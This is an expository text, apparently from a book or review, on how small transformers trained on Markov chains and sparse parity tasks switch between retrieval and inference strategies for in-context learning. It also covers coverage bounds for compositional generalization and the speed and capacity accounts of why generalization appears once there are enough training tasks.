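He and colleagues had to infer their networks' methods from answers and activation patterns. With Markov chains, researchers can write a formula for each likely strategy and check which one matches a network's outputs. Park, Lubana and colleagues did this in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) for transformers trained on a limited set of chains. They found that a network can move between four strategies during training, and that the strategy that works best on new chains is often temporary.

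A task in this experiment is one transition matrix with ten states. Before training, Park and colleagues drew K matrices at random, sampling each row from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. They trained separate networks with K = 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 2,048. For each training sequence, they picked one of the K chains and generated 512 new states from it, so the same K chains were used throughout training. A two-layer transformer predicted each next state from an input that had no label identifying the chain.

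The researchers tested each network by giving it 400 states from a training chain or a newly drawn one. They used contexts ending in each of the ten states to get a complete transition matrix from the network's predictions. The error is the KL divergence between this matrix and the true one, with each row weighted by how often the chain visits the corresponding state.

### The four formulas

The four strategies combine retrieval or inference from context with unigram or bigram statistics.

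Write Tₖ(i, j) for the probability that stored chain k moves from state i to state j. If the current state is i, both kinds of retrieval predict

P(next state is j) = Σₖ wₖ Tₖ(i, j)

The weight wₖ is proportional to pₖLₖ, where pₖ is the share of training sequences that come from chain k and Lₖ is a score for how well chain k fits the context x₁, …, xₜ. The scores are:

- Bigram retrieval: Lₖ = Tₖ(x₁, x₂) × Tₖ(x₂, x₃) × … × Tₖ(xₜ₋₁, xₜ)
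- Unigram retrieval: Lₖ = πₖ(x₁) × πₖ(x₂) × … × πₖ(xₜ), where πₖ is the stationary distribution of chain k

Unigram retrieval ignores the order of the states when it scores the chains. It still uses the current state to make its prediction, because it reads the probabilities from row i of each stored matrix.

The two kinds of inference use only counts from the context:

- Unigram inference: P(next state is j) = mⱼ / t, where mⱼ is the number of times state j has occurred
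- Bigram inference: P(next state is j) = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + C), the add-one formula, with cᵢⱼ of the nᵢ moves out of i going to j, and C states in all

Bigram retrieval is the exact Bayesian calculation for the training data, apart from the small amount of information in the first state, so no other strategy does better on training chains. Bigram inference is the corresponding calculation for new chains. The unigram versions discard useful information, but a network can learn them without first forming an induction head.

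Park and colleagues also tried two variants that retrieve a chain and then predict the long-run share of each state, but these added little to the description of the networks. Gibson and colleagues later found that the same four predictors describe their own networks well across different numbers of training tasks and throughout training.

### A worked example

Suppose the training set contains two chains, each with states A and B, used equally often. One chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The context is A A A B B, and the network has to predict whether B comes next.

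The context contains three stays and one switch. The first chain produces these moves with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729, and the second with probability 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009. Bigram retrieval therefore puts 98.8% of its weight on the first chain and gives B a probability of 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or 0.89.

Unigram retrieval gives the two chains equal weight because each spends half its time in A and half in B, so it averages 0.9 and 0.1 to get 0.50. Unigram inference counts two Bs in five states and gives 0.40. Bigram inference uses only the moves out of B. The context contains one, which goes to B, so the estimate is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 0.67.

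The last column gives the probability of staying that each strategy eventually predicts in a long context from a new chain whose true probability of staying is 0.6.

| Strategy | Probability of B after A A A B B | Long context from the new chain |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram retrieval | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unigram inference | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Bigram inference | 0.67 | 0.60 |

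Each stay multiplies the odds in favour of the first stored chain over the second by nine, and each switch divides them by nine. After ten moves with six stays and four switches, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the first chain. After a hundred moves in the same proportion, they are 9²⁰ to 1, so extra context makes retrieval worse, as it did with the half-red urn.

With no context, retrieval averages the two stored chains and predicts 0.50, which is closer to the true value of 0.60 than the 0.90 it predicts with a long context. As the context grows, its error rises from 0.02 to 0.23 on the measure that Park and colleagues use. They found that this generally happens when chains have many states. A new ten-state matrix is usually further from the nearest stored matrix than from the average of all matrices, so choosing the nearest one gives a larger error than using the average.

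### Telling the strategies apart

The first diagnostic test shuffles the states in the context, which keeps the number of times each state occurs but removes the information about which state follows which. Rearranging the example as A B A A B leaves the two unigram predictions at 0.50 and 0.40, while bigram retrieval falls from 0.89 to 0.11 and bigram inference from 0.67 to 0.33. Park and colleagues measured how much shuffling raised a network's error and divided the increase by the error of a predictor that uses only how often each state occurs in the chain in the long run. A score near zero means the network relies on unigrams.

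To detect retrieval, they used a chain that was not in the training set. They also drew a fresh set of K matrices that the network had never encountered. If a network infers the chain from context, its predicted matrix should on average be no closer to the training set than to the fresh set. If it retrieves a stored chain, its predictions will resemble one of the training matrices. The score is

1 − (distance to the nearest training matrix) / (distance to the nearest fresh matrix)

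where distance means KL divergence. The test needs a new chain because, on a training chain, good inference would also produce something close to a training matrix. It probably works best when the network has settled on a single stored chain, since a blend of many chains need not be close to any one of them.

Together, the two scores divided the combinations of task count and training time into four regions, one for each strategy. In each region, the formula for that strategy was also the closest to the network's outputs. This is a useful check because the scores don't depend on the formulas.

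Near the boundaries, a network's outputs fall between those of different strategies, so the researchers fitted them as a weighted mix of all four predictors. They chose non-negative weights, adding up to one, that minimized the average squared difference from the network's probabilities. A single prediction can't determine the weights. In the example, 0.78 could come from an equal mix of bigram retrieval and bigram inference, or from 72% bigram retrieval and 28% unigram retrieval. The strategies disagree in different ways on different sequences, so only some mixes fit many sequences at once.

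The fits were very close, with a squared error of about 0.001 in most conditions and up to about 0.005 at the boundaries. As a control, the team added four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always gave the first state a probability of one. The fit gave these almost no weight. This is good evidence that the four formulas describe what the networks output, but a network can produce outputs that match a mixture of the four without running four separate procedures.

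Park and colleagues looked for stored chains inside the networks. They converted each neuron in the last feedforward block into a distribution over next states, then searched for the neuron whose distribution was closest to a given row of a transition matrix. The figures are average KL divergences between a row and its closest neuron.

| Training chains | Rows from training chains | Rows from unseen chains |
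|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An untrained network scored 0.34. The network trained on four chains had clearly stored something specific to them, while the network trained on 2,048 matched its training rows hardly better than new ones. The small gap at 64 chains is harder to interpret because those chains have 640 rows in total and the block has only 256 neurons, so a network that had memorized every row couldn't have a separate neuron for each. Consistent with this, the researchers had to combine more neurons to reproduce a row as the number of chains grew.

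### From retrieval to inference and back

After 839 training steps, networks trained on few chains did well on those chains and badly on new ones. As the number of chains rose, error on new chains fell slowly and then dropped abruptly at around 64 chains. Above that number, networks did almost as well on new chains as on training ones. Error on the training chains rose slightly, as it did in the polynomial and modular arithmetic experiments.

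The threshold of 64 depends on when the researchers measured it. They measured at 839 steps, less than 1% of the full training run of about 108,000 steps. They found the same threshold when they measured each network at the step where it performed best on unseen chains, but that measurement also leaves out what happened later in training.

With 128 chains, error on both training and unseen chains dropped at about 600 steps. The network formed a statistical induction head at that point, as it does when every chain is new. The number of chains hardly affected when this happened. After the drop, error on training chains kept falling, but error on unseen chains began to rise. This transient generalization occurred mainly with 32 to 1,024 chains. With 2,048 chains, the network did not noticeably return to retrieval within the training budget.

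According to the fitted weights, a network trained on 64 chains began with unigram inference and moved to bigram inference at the drop. After about 1,000 steps, bigram retrieval slowly replaced bigram inference. A network trained on only four chains went from unigram inference to unigram retrieval and then to bigram retrieval, without a period of bigram inference.

Park and colleagues fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains, then used the same weights to combine the four predictors on unseen chains. This mix reproduced the drop in error and the later rise. In one network trained on 128 chains, the weights showed a switch to bigram inference. Error on unseen chains changed sharply at that point, while error on training chains changed smoothly.

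This works because bigram retrieval and bigram inference, which behave very differently on new chains, also differ slightly on training chains. In a sequence of 400 states, a ten-state chain visits each state about 40 times on average. With that many visits, bigram inference typically misjudges a probability of 0.1 by about 0.04, while retrieval can avoid most of that error by matching the sequence to a stored chain.

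The predicted error on unseen chains was consistently slightly higher than the actual error. Park and colleagues suggest that the network may use retrieval more readily when a sequence resembles its training chains. A fixed set of weights can't represent this dependence. If they are right, the network could keep some ability to infer new chains even after it comes to rely on retrieval for the training data.

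A more extreme test used a context that cycled through the states 0, 1, 2, a pattern that the random matrices would almost never produce. While the network used mostly unigram inference, its predictions did not depend on the current state. During the bigram inference period, it continued the pattern perfectly. After it returned to bigram retrieval, it instead generated a sequence that followed the most similar training chain, and its accuracy fell to one in three.

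The team also gave sequences of digits from random chains to Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 family of language models. When the prompt didn't mention Markov chains, the models' error was between those of unigram and bigram inference, and the larger models did better. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model that the process was Markovian improved its predictions substantially. These models have probably learned to use transitions in unfamiliar sequences, but comparing errors doesn't establish which strategy they use.

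The general solution lasts longer when the number of training tasks, K, is larger. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, on urns, regression and classification, the time until a network moves from generalization to memorization grows faster than linearly with K. In the small regression network that Raventós and colleagues trained, the turning point grew only roughly as the square root of K, so no single scaling rule fits these experiments.

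A single trained network can also change strategy with context length. With 16 or 32 chains and enough training, the error on an unseen chain rose and then fell as the context grew. The fitted weights suggest that the network used bigram retrieval on short contexts and assigned high probability to the wrong stored chain, then relied more on unigram inference on longer ones. Even after the error fell, the network hadn't learned the new chain's transitions.

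### The beliefs behind a prediction

All these comparisons use a network's prediction of the next state, but two networks can make the same prediction under quite different assumptions about the chain. In the two-chain example, retrieval allows only staying probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and with no context it gives a 0.50 chance of staying. A predictor that treats every staying probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely also gives 0.50.

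Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, distinguished such cases by having the network generate a long continuation one state at a time. They estimated a transition matrix by counting the transitions in the completed sequence, then repeated the process many times. In the example, the retrieving network would produce continuations that stay in the same state about 90% or 10% of the time, while the other network's continuations would have a wide range of rates. Together, the estimates approximate the network's posterior over chains, or its prior if generation starts from an empty context.

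They trained two-layer networks on 4 to 2,048 ten-state chains, much as Park and colleagues had. With four chains, the estimated prior matched the training set, though less clearly than in their experiments on urns and regression. As the number of chains increased, the networks' posterior moved away from the stored chains and towards the posterior for the full family of chains. With eight chains, the networks' posterior first approached the full-family posterior during training, then returned to the stored chains.

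Transient generalization with only eight chains is surprising, because Park and colleagues observed it mainly with 32 or more. One possible reason is that Aswadi and colleagues used contexts of just eight states, which contain only seven transitions and typically none from about half of the ten states. For those states, bigram inference gives every next state the same probability. A barely trained network also gives nearly equal probabilities, so it would seem to generalize if researchers compared only its predictions. The estimated posterior is more informative, because a network that always predicts nearly equal probabilities would generate sequences whose transition matrices are all close to uniform rather than varied.

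The method's weakness is that it assumes the network's generated sequences eventually behave as if they came from one fixed but unknown chain. This holds for an ideal Bayesian predictor, but Aswadi and colleagues could not verify it for a trained transformer. In their regression experiment, the estimated posterior on new tasks matched neither reference, and they couldn't tell whether the network's true posterior was unusual or the method had failed. Their results therefore support the earlier account for Markov chains but don't establish it.

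### Wider networks, fewer states and different tokens

Making the network four times wider raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference 16-fold, from 64 to 1,024. A wider network can still carry out bigram inference, so Park and colleagues conclude that it learns the retrieval strategies too quickly for inference to take over.

When Park and colleagues gave every network the same amount of computation, smaller networks found bigram inference more reliably. This appears to contradict Kirsch and colleagues, who found that only large networks generalized to unseen image scrambles. The difference may come from how each team equalized training across network sizes. When Park and colleagues trained every network for 10,000 steps instead, larger ones did better on unseen chains. A network four times wider has roughly 16 times as many weights, so it completes only about a sixteenth as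 many steps with the same computation. Park and colleagues argue that Kirsch and colleagues' result reflects faster learning per step in larger networks, although they didn't rerun the image experiment with equal computation.

Changing only the feedforward blocks had a similar effect. In the standard network, each block was four times as wide as the rest. Bigram inference appeared with 32 chains when the blocks were a quarter as wide as the rest, but never appeared with 64 chains when they were 16 times as wide. The number of attention heads made little difference. Replacing rotary encoding with learned position vectors favoured unigram retrieval and raised the observed threshold to 256 chains. The threshold therefore depends strongly on the network's design, even when the data are the same.

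The input format also affects which strategies the network learns. In another experiment, each token identified both the current state and the previous one, so there were 100 tokens for transitions and 10 for the first state. The network could then count transitions by counting tokens, without using attention to pair neighbouring states. Unigram retrieval disappeared, presumably because bigram retrieval was now just as easy to learn and gave better predictions.

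With two states instead of ten, bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. Park and colleagues attribute this to how easily a network can store two-state matrices, which is plausible because each has only two free numbers, compared with 90 for a ten-state matrix. Another reason to expect the result is that two numbers between 0 and 1 define a point in a square, and 2,048 random points cover that square densely. A new chain will typically be about 0.01 from the nearest stored one, while the sampling noise in 400 states leaves an uncertainty of about 0.03 in each number. Several stored chains then fit the context about equally well, and averaging them gives nearly the same answer as bigram inference. A network that retrieves stored chains therefore predicts new chains almost as well as one that infers, and the two are hard to distinguish by their outputs.

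### When retrieval becomes inference

*A Unified Perspective on Task Retrieval and Learning in In-Context Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses this overlap mathematically. It studies the finite-prior Bayes predictor, which is the ideal predictor for training data from K chains and uses the same kind of calculation as bigram retrieval.

When K is small, this predictor finds the stored chain that best fits the context, and its error falls exponentially with context length. In the two-chain example, if the true chain stays with probability 0.9, ten moves contain nine stays and one switch on average, which puts the odds in favor of the correct chain at 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1. Doubling the context squares those odds. The paper also shows that a small transformer, with two layers and one attention head per layer, can implement this kind of retrieval.

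When K is large, the same predictor approaches one that estimates transitions from the context. Its error still decreases with context length, but learning probabilities from counts usually takes much more context than recognizing a known chain. The typical error of an estimated probability is proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much context.

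A shift towards inference at high K therefore doesn't always require a network to abandon retrieval. For two-state chains, 2,048 stored matrices are enough to make the formulas nearly agree. For ten-state chains they are far too few, because random points in 90 dimensions remain far apart. In calculations by Park and colleagues, adding more stored matrices hardly brought the nearest one closer. The ideal predictor would still favour the stored chains at K = 2,048, yet the trained network used bigram inference, so the explanation must involve the network or its training. The ICML analysis points to architectural constraints, which can push a transformer towards inference because it needs less capacity than storing a large set of chains.

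### One chain under many labels

Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, tested a wider range of task counts and network sizes on chains with 30 states. They trained two-layer, single-head transformers on 1 to 10,000 chains, with hidden sizes (how many numbers represent each position) from 8 to 512. The chains' transition matrices were sparse, with most of each row's probability on a few next states, and every training sequence was 1,000 states long. They tested the networks on chains outside the training set and averaged the results over five runs.

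The networks fell into three regimes:

- With few chains, networks overfitted. They predicted training chains well, but their loss on new chains increased, especially in large networks. Attention was uniform over the whole context.
- With many chains and a hidden size of 32 or less, networks underfitted and did poorly on both training and new chains.
- With many chains and a larger hidden size, networks suddenly began to generalize, and their attention showed the pattern of an induction head.

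Lepage and colleagues connect the limit of 32 to the 30 states, since a network with fewer dimensions than states can't give each state a fully separate direction. Park and colleagues used ten states and networks at least 32 wide, which may be why they did not report an underfitting regime. But Lepage and colleagues trained every network for the same 10,000 steps, so the small ones may have failed partly because they learned more slowly. With longer training, some of the networks that generalized might also have returned to their stored chains, as the ten-state networks did.

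Lepage and colleagues got their most surprising result by training on a single chain. A network trained on one transition matrix normally memorizes it immediately. To prevent this, they randomly renamed the 30 states for each sequence. State 5 might become state 12 in one sequence and state 27 in the next, with the rows and columns of the matrix reordered to match. The same matrix could then appear in up to 30! (about 3 × 10³²) versions, so the network could no longer rely on a fixed table. Networks trained this way did about as well on new chains as networks trained on a newly drawn chain for every sequence.

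Renaming the states raises K from one to a practically unlimited number, even though the experimenters drew only one matrix. Its effect depends on the number of states, because a ten-state chain has about 3.6 million possible namings but a two-state chain has only two, which a network could easily store. The renamed chains also share the same set of probabilities, arranged differently, so they are less varied than independently drawn chains. This lower variety did little harm, which suggests that, for sparse 30-state chains, varying the arrangement was enough to make memorization impractical and induction worthwhile.

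Renaming still leaves the network with a fixed list of 30 states. To remove that limit, Lepage and colleagues represented the states in each sequence with a new set of random orthogonal vectors, but induction heads no longer formed. They suspected that the vectors used every dimension and left the first layer no free space to store the previous state. Induction heads formed again after they added a block of zeros to each vector and enlarged the network to four layers with two heads each.

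The resulting network was trained only on 30-state chains but could predict chains with more than twice as many states, though its error was slightly higher than that of the count-based estimate. A standard network has no representation for a 31st state, and its predictions also got worse on chains with fewer than 30 states.

Training had also tuned the standard network to sparse chains. It did very well on new matrices as sparse as those in training, but its error rose considerably when the transition probabilities were spread more evenly. The count-based formula was much less affected because Lepage and colleagues matched its prior to each test by replacing the 1 in the add-one formula with the appropriate Dirichlet parameter. The network with random vectors did slightly worse than the standard network near the training distribution but lost less accuracy away from it. These results show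 that a network can still depend on the distribution its training chains came from after it stops relying on the individual chains.

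## Sparse parity with and without intermediate steps

In the Markov-chain experiments, training on more tasks was usually enough to push a network towards a general rule. But with sparse parity, a transformer trained to give only final answers typically does little better than guessing, however many tasks it trains on. If it also writes out intermediate results, training on about 120 tasks lets it solve thousands of others, provided those 120 contain the right parts.

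### Forty-five tasks that transformers fail to learn

A parity function counts the 1s at certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s. It outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. In sparse parity, only a few positions matter. These positions define the task, and the network isn't given them. If they are positions 3 and 7, the output for the string 1011001001 is 0, because both positions hold a 1.

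There are 45 ways to choose two secret positions among ten, so K, the number of training tasks, can't exceed 45. The network receives random strings with their answers, all from one task, and then must answer a new string. Any two of the 45 functions disagree on half of all strings, so each example rules out about half of the wrong tasks, and ten examples usually leave only the right one. A network could easily store all 45 tasks and solve the problem by retrieving the one that fits the examples.

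Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, gave transformers 139 examples before the final string. The transformers were 53.7% accurate with two secret positions among ten and 49.1% accurate with three among twenty, where guessing gives about 50%. The examples contained enough information to solve both tasks. An ordinary feedforward network trained from scratch on 139 examples of a single two-position task reached 100%. The network failed with three positions among twenty, as the transformers had, but Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, would have worked.

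Bhattamishra and colleagues did not hold out any functions for testing. With only 45 possible tasks, the transformer must have trained on each one many times, so its poor performance means it failed to learn even the tasks it had seen. *Task Generalization with Autoregressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did hold out tasks. Accuracy on unseen tasks stayed near chance however many of the 45 the networks trained on. The networks also failed on the training tasks, so these experiments show no threshold number of tasks at which generalization begins.

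Kim and colleagues found that networks stuck on this problem reach about 55% accuracy. That is the best possible score for a predictor that ignores the examples, so the margin above 50% is no sign of learning from them. If a string contains five 1s and five 0s, for example, 25 of the 45 possible pairs of positions hold one of each, so "odd" is a slightly better guess than "even". Averaging the accuracy of the better guess over all strings gives 55.5%.

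Parity is hard to learn because a partly correct solution is no more accurate than guessing. If the secret positions are 3 and 7, a network that has found only position 3 still gets half the answers wrong. Training works by small improvements, and here there are almost none to make. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw the transformer's gradients fall close to zero after a few training steps. They did not see this with easier functions, and they left the exact cause open.

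They also tried easier contexts that begin with one string for each secret position, with a 1 in that position and 0s everywhere else. A transformer trained on these contexts answered the later strings perfectly. It could therefore calculate a parity once the examples made the secret positions obvious, which suggests that the hard part is finding those positions from random strings.

The failure also depends on how the network is trained and built. When Kim and colleagues mixed parity with one other function class, the network took 26,500 training steps on average to leave its plateau on two-position parity. With five other classes, it took 2,300. These networks wrote no intermediate steps, so transformers can solve the problem directly, though ordinary training rarely gets them to do so. Park, Park and colleagues (*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, 2024) found that a transformer was still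 at chance after 500,000 training steps, while Mamba, a network that carries a running state along the sequence instead of using attention, learned the task.

### Writing down the running parity

Abedsoltan and colleagues made the problem much easier by having the network write the running parity after each secret position. Suppose the secret positions in 1011001001 are 3, 7 and 8, which hold 1, 1 and 0. The network writes 1, 0 and 0, and the last number is the answer. The examples in the context also contain these steps, which language-model researchers call a chain of thought.

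The steps split one hard search into several easy ones. The first written number is a copy of the bit at the first secret position, so the network can find that position by checking which input column always matches that number. The second number differs from the first exactly when the bit at the second secret position is 1, so the network can find that position in the same way. With three secret positions among 15, this takes three searches through 15 columns, or 45 checks. Without the steps, a network would have to find the right combination among 455. With seven secret positions, there are 105 checks with the steps and 6,435 combinations without them.

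With written steps, a network can also benefit from learning part of the solution. If it has found only the first secret position, it gets the first written number right on every string, and the loss falls. For parity, *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) concludes that transformers trained with written steps need exponentially fewer samples than those trained without, because each step depends on very little of the earlier text.

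*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity with written steps and then, after further training that gradually removes the steps, output the answer directly. The proof covers a single fixed parity and doesn't extend to the harder problem where a network has to find new secret positions in every context.

### Why a few tasks can cover a large family

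Abedsoltan and colleagues generalize this format to tasks with T steps, each of which uses one of D options. For parity, T is the number of secret positions and the options are the D positions in the string. If every step can use any option, there are D^T tasks but only D × T parts, where a part is one option at one step. With D = 15 and T = 3, there are 3,375 tasks and 45 parts.

A learner that knows all 45 parts can handle any of the 3,375 tasks by checking which of the 15 options at each step fits the examples. To learn all the parts, it needs training tasks that together contain every option at every step. Working out how many tasks this takes is a version of the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get a full set of cards when each packet contains one random card.

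Suppose the experimenters draw n training tasks at random, with every option equally likely at every step. A task has a probability of 1 − 1/D of not using a particular option at a particular step. The probability that all n tasks miss it is

(1 − 1/D)ⁿ ≤ e^(−n/D)

There are DT parts, and the probability that at least one is missing can't be greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

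P(some part is missing) ≤ DT e^(−n/D)

Setting the right-hand side to 1/100 and solving for n gives

n = D ln(100DT)

For D = 15 and T = 3, the bound is 15 × ln 4,500, or about 126 tasks, which makes the chance of a missing part at most 1%. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible tasks by 15 but hardly changes the bound, because T appears only inside the logarithm.

Drawing tasks at random accounts for much of that number. Fifteen well-chosen tasks would cover all 45 parts, for example if the first task used option 1 at every step, the second used option 2, and so on. Fewer than 15 couldn't cover them all, since each task supplies only one option per step.

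Besides coverage, the theorem requires that each step have a finite set of options, that the training tasks be drawn independently and uniformly at random, and that the training data contain enough examples of each task to identify its parts. Different options must also produce detectably different outputs, and the context of a new task must contain enough examples to tell the options apart. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, some learner can generalize to all D^T tasks with high probability. They don't prove that a transformer trained by gradient descent is such a learner, so that has to be tested.

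In the terms used for urns and Markov chains, this learner still relies on retrieval, but of parts instead of whole tasks. It can therefore succeed on thousands of unseen tasks without inferring anything it hasn't stored, as long as their parts are familiar. Some of the unseen tasks in modular arithmetic were also new combinations of familiar coefficients.

### Testing the prediction on transformers

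Abedsoltan and colleagues trained transformers on about 122 parity tasks with the intermediate steps written out. The tasks had 3 to 7 secret positions out of 15, and accuracy on unseen tasks was above 95% for each number of secret positions. The table compares the number of training tasks with the size of each task family and with the bound.

| Secret positions | Possible tasks | D ln(100DT) | Share of tasks covered by 122 |
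|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 455 | 126 | 27% |
| 4 | 1,365 | 130 | 9% |
| 5 | 3,003 | 134 | 4% |
| 6 | 5,005 | 137 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 6,435 | 139 | 1.9% |

The number of possible tasks grew 14-fold, but the same number of training tasks was still enough. This matches the prediction from the coupon-collector argument and would be very hard to explain if the networks were storing whole tasks.

The experiment matches the bound less closely than it appears to. The theorem assumes D^T tasks with an independent choice at every step, but a parity task is a set of distinct positions, which the experiment apparently lists in ascending order, so the options at each step are far from equally likely. For example, with three secret positions among 15, position 13 can come first only in the task {13, 14, 15}, so a random sample of 122 tasks will probably contain no task that starts with 13.

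Such gaps lower average accuracy only slightly, because parts that are rare in training are equally rare in the test. If the experimenters draw 122 tasks at random, only about 2% of the unseen three-position tasks should contain a part that never appeared in training. For seven-position tasks, the figure is at most about 4%. A network could fail on all of these and still score above 95%.

Abedsoltan and colleagues looked for the parts inside the networks by training linear classifiers on the activations. The classifiers could recover the secret positions. The input never states these positions, so the network must have worked them out from the examples, as the theorem's learner would. This doesn't show that the network uses them, which researchers could test by changing the positions encoded in the activations.

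The team also tested two other families of tasks, one where the hidden choices were the operations in a chain of arithmetic and one where they were the languages in a chain of translations. In both cases, transformers again generalized from a small set of tasks to a much larger family. For translation, however, the number of training tasks needed grew linearly with the number of steps, rather than logarithmically as the theory predicts.

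With 15 options, going from three steps to six adds only about 10 tasks to the bound, while linear growth would double the number. One possible reason for the difference is that the theorem assumes the learner can identify each part perfectly from its training data. A real translation model makes some mistakes at every step, and an early one can spoil the rest of the chain, so the model may need more training on each part as chains get longer. Even so, linear growth is far slower than the family's exponential growth.

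### A missing value and a missing pair

The number of training tasks can be a poor predictor of accuracy on new tasks when the training tasks aren't a random sample. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed from training every task that had one particular value at one particular step, and the network's accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. When they instead removed every task containing a particular pair of secret positions, accuracy on the omitted tasks was 96.2%.

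Choosing three secret positions among ten, listed in ascending order, gives 120 tasks. In 20 of them, position 5 is the second secret position. Removing these leaves 100 training tasks, or 83% of the family, which is more than the 80 tasks that the formula gives for D = 10 and T = 3. But none of the remaining tasks uses position 5 at the second step, so the network never sees that option, however long it trains. A learner that chooses only among options it has stored will pick some other position, and the bit there gives the right answer about half the time.

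Eight of the 120 tasks contain both position 4 and position 6. Removing them eliminates this pair, but each position still appears with other partners at every step where it can occur. The network also doesn't need to have seen the pair to calculate the parity. To add the bit at position 6, it needs only the running parity, a single 0 or 1, regardless of which earlier positions produced it.

The 45.6% result also suggests that the trained network learned separate options for each step and couldn't carry one over to another. In this example, training would still have included position 5 as the first or third secret position. A fully general procedure would find it by searching all ten positions at every step.

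### Coverage in other compositional tasks

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, had found a similar pattern when the input named the functions to apply, so the network didn't have to infer them from examples. Each of the five positions in a chain had its own four functions plus the option of doing nothing, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Transformers trained on a small share of these generalized to many of the others, and generalized better when they wrote out intermediate results. But when each function always appeared in its usual position during training, the networks failed on some combinations that put functions in other positions.

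In the coupon-collector argument, a part counts as learned once it has appeared, but how well networks learn it also depends on how often it appears. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on chains of six functions and gradually changed how often each function occurred at each place in the chain, in both training and testing. Accuracy fell steadily as the training and test distributions moved apart, even in networks that wrote intermediate steps. When the functions were random one-to-one substitutions of letters, changing the frequency of neighbouring pairs had little effect on accuracy except in extreme cases, which fits the parity result.

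Which pairs of components appear together in training can matter more in physical tasks than in parity. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) studies instructions with three components and 64 possible combinations. Success on an unseen combination tended to rise with the number of its pairs that had appeared in training. Training on 16 combinations that preserved the relevant pairs gave 78.2% success on unseen combinations, close to the 78.6% overall success rate after training on all 64. Each step in parity needs only one bit from the steps before it, whereas a robot's earlier actions can change the scene in many ways that affect the next action, so having seen each component in training may not be enough.

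Pruthi and colleagues also found that some apparently new tasks effectively repeat ones from training. Sorting a string and then shifting its letters often gives the same result as shifting and then sorting, so a network that has learned one order can pass a test on the other. Networks trained only on final answers relied heavily on such overlaps. On the letter substitutions, where every combination produced a different overall function, their accuracy on unseen combinations was zero, while networks that wrote intermediate steps were nearly perfect. Sparse parity would have the same overlaps if the secret positions could be listed in any order, since 3 then 7 and 7 then 3 define the same function.

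## Circuits and thresholds in networks trained on Markov chains

In sparse parity, a network can handle thousands of tasks by storing a few dozen shared parts. Randomly drawn Markov chains have no parts in common, so a network has to store each chain separately or infer its transitions from the context. Researchers disagree about why networks switch to a general rule as the number of training tasks grows, and the modular arithmetic experiments suggested two possible reasons. On the capacity view, the network runs out of room to store tasks. On the speed view, it has enough room, but the circuit for the general rule forms first.

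If speed matters, slowing down the general circuit should raise the task-count threshold even though the network stays the same size, and a network above the threshold should still be able to memorize its tasks eventually. If only capacity matters, slowing the circuit should make no difference, and a network above the threshold should never be able to memorize its tasks. Gibson and colleagues tested these predictions on ten-state chains and concluded that there are two thresholds, one set by speed and a much higher one probably set by capacity.

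### Speed and capacity in simpler models

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) first worked out the speed view in detail for a labelling problem, in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They drew K random items, each a list of 63 numbers, and randomly labelled each +1 or −1. A training sequence contained 100 labelled items, followed by one of the same items without its label. A one-layer transformer could predict the missing label by memorizing the labels of all K items or by finding the matching item in the context and copying its label. They tested copying with sequences of new items and memory with sequences that had no matching item.

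The network memorized when K was well below 10,000 and copied when K was well above it. To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model that adds the outputs of a feedforward block, which memorizes, and an attention head, which copies. The two parts share no weights, but they train on the same loss. Once the feedforward block gets nearly all the labels right, the remaining errors are too small to train the attention head.

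In this model, the attention head learns at a rate proportional to c/N, where N is the number of items in the context and c is the average probability that the feedforward block gives to the wrong label. This probability starts at about one half and falls as the block memorizes. The sum of c over training is the total signal available to the attention head. The head learns to copy if this total exceeds a threshold proportional to N.

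The total also shows whether capacity is the limit. If the feedforward block could never memorize all the items, c would stay above zero and the total would grow without bound, so the head would always eventually learn to copy. Nguyen and Reddy trained feedforward blocks separately on 500 to 50,000 items and found that the total was always finite. The blocks could therefore memorize at least 50,000 items, five times the threshold of 10,000.

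The total grew roughly as K^0.7 and the required amount is proportional to N, so the threshold should grow with context length as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent in the original transformer was 1.41, so doubling the context raised the threshold about 2.7-fold. This is good evidence for the speed view in this network, although Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out capacity limits elsewhere.

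In contrast, *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) found a threshold in a model where no race can take place. The model is a single simplified attention layer that does linear regression, and a formula gives its best weights directly. With long contexts and plenty of data, the gap between the errors on new and training tasks shrinks to zero when K reaches the number of input dimensions. The layer is too simple to carry out retrieval exactly, so it can't keep improving on its training tasks by storing them.

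Full transformers are much more flexible. The transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained on eight-dimensional regression changed its behaviour at more than 16,000 tasks, but this formula gives a threshold of about eight. The linear model shows that a limited network can have a threshold without a race, but it doesn't explain where the threshold lies in a transformer.

### Tracing the circuits

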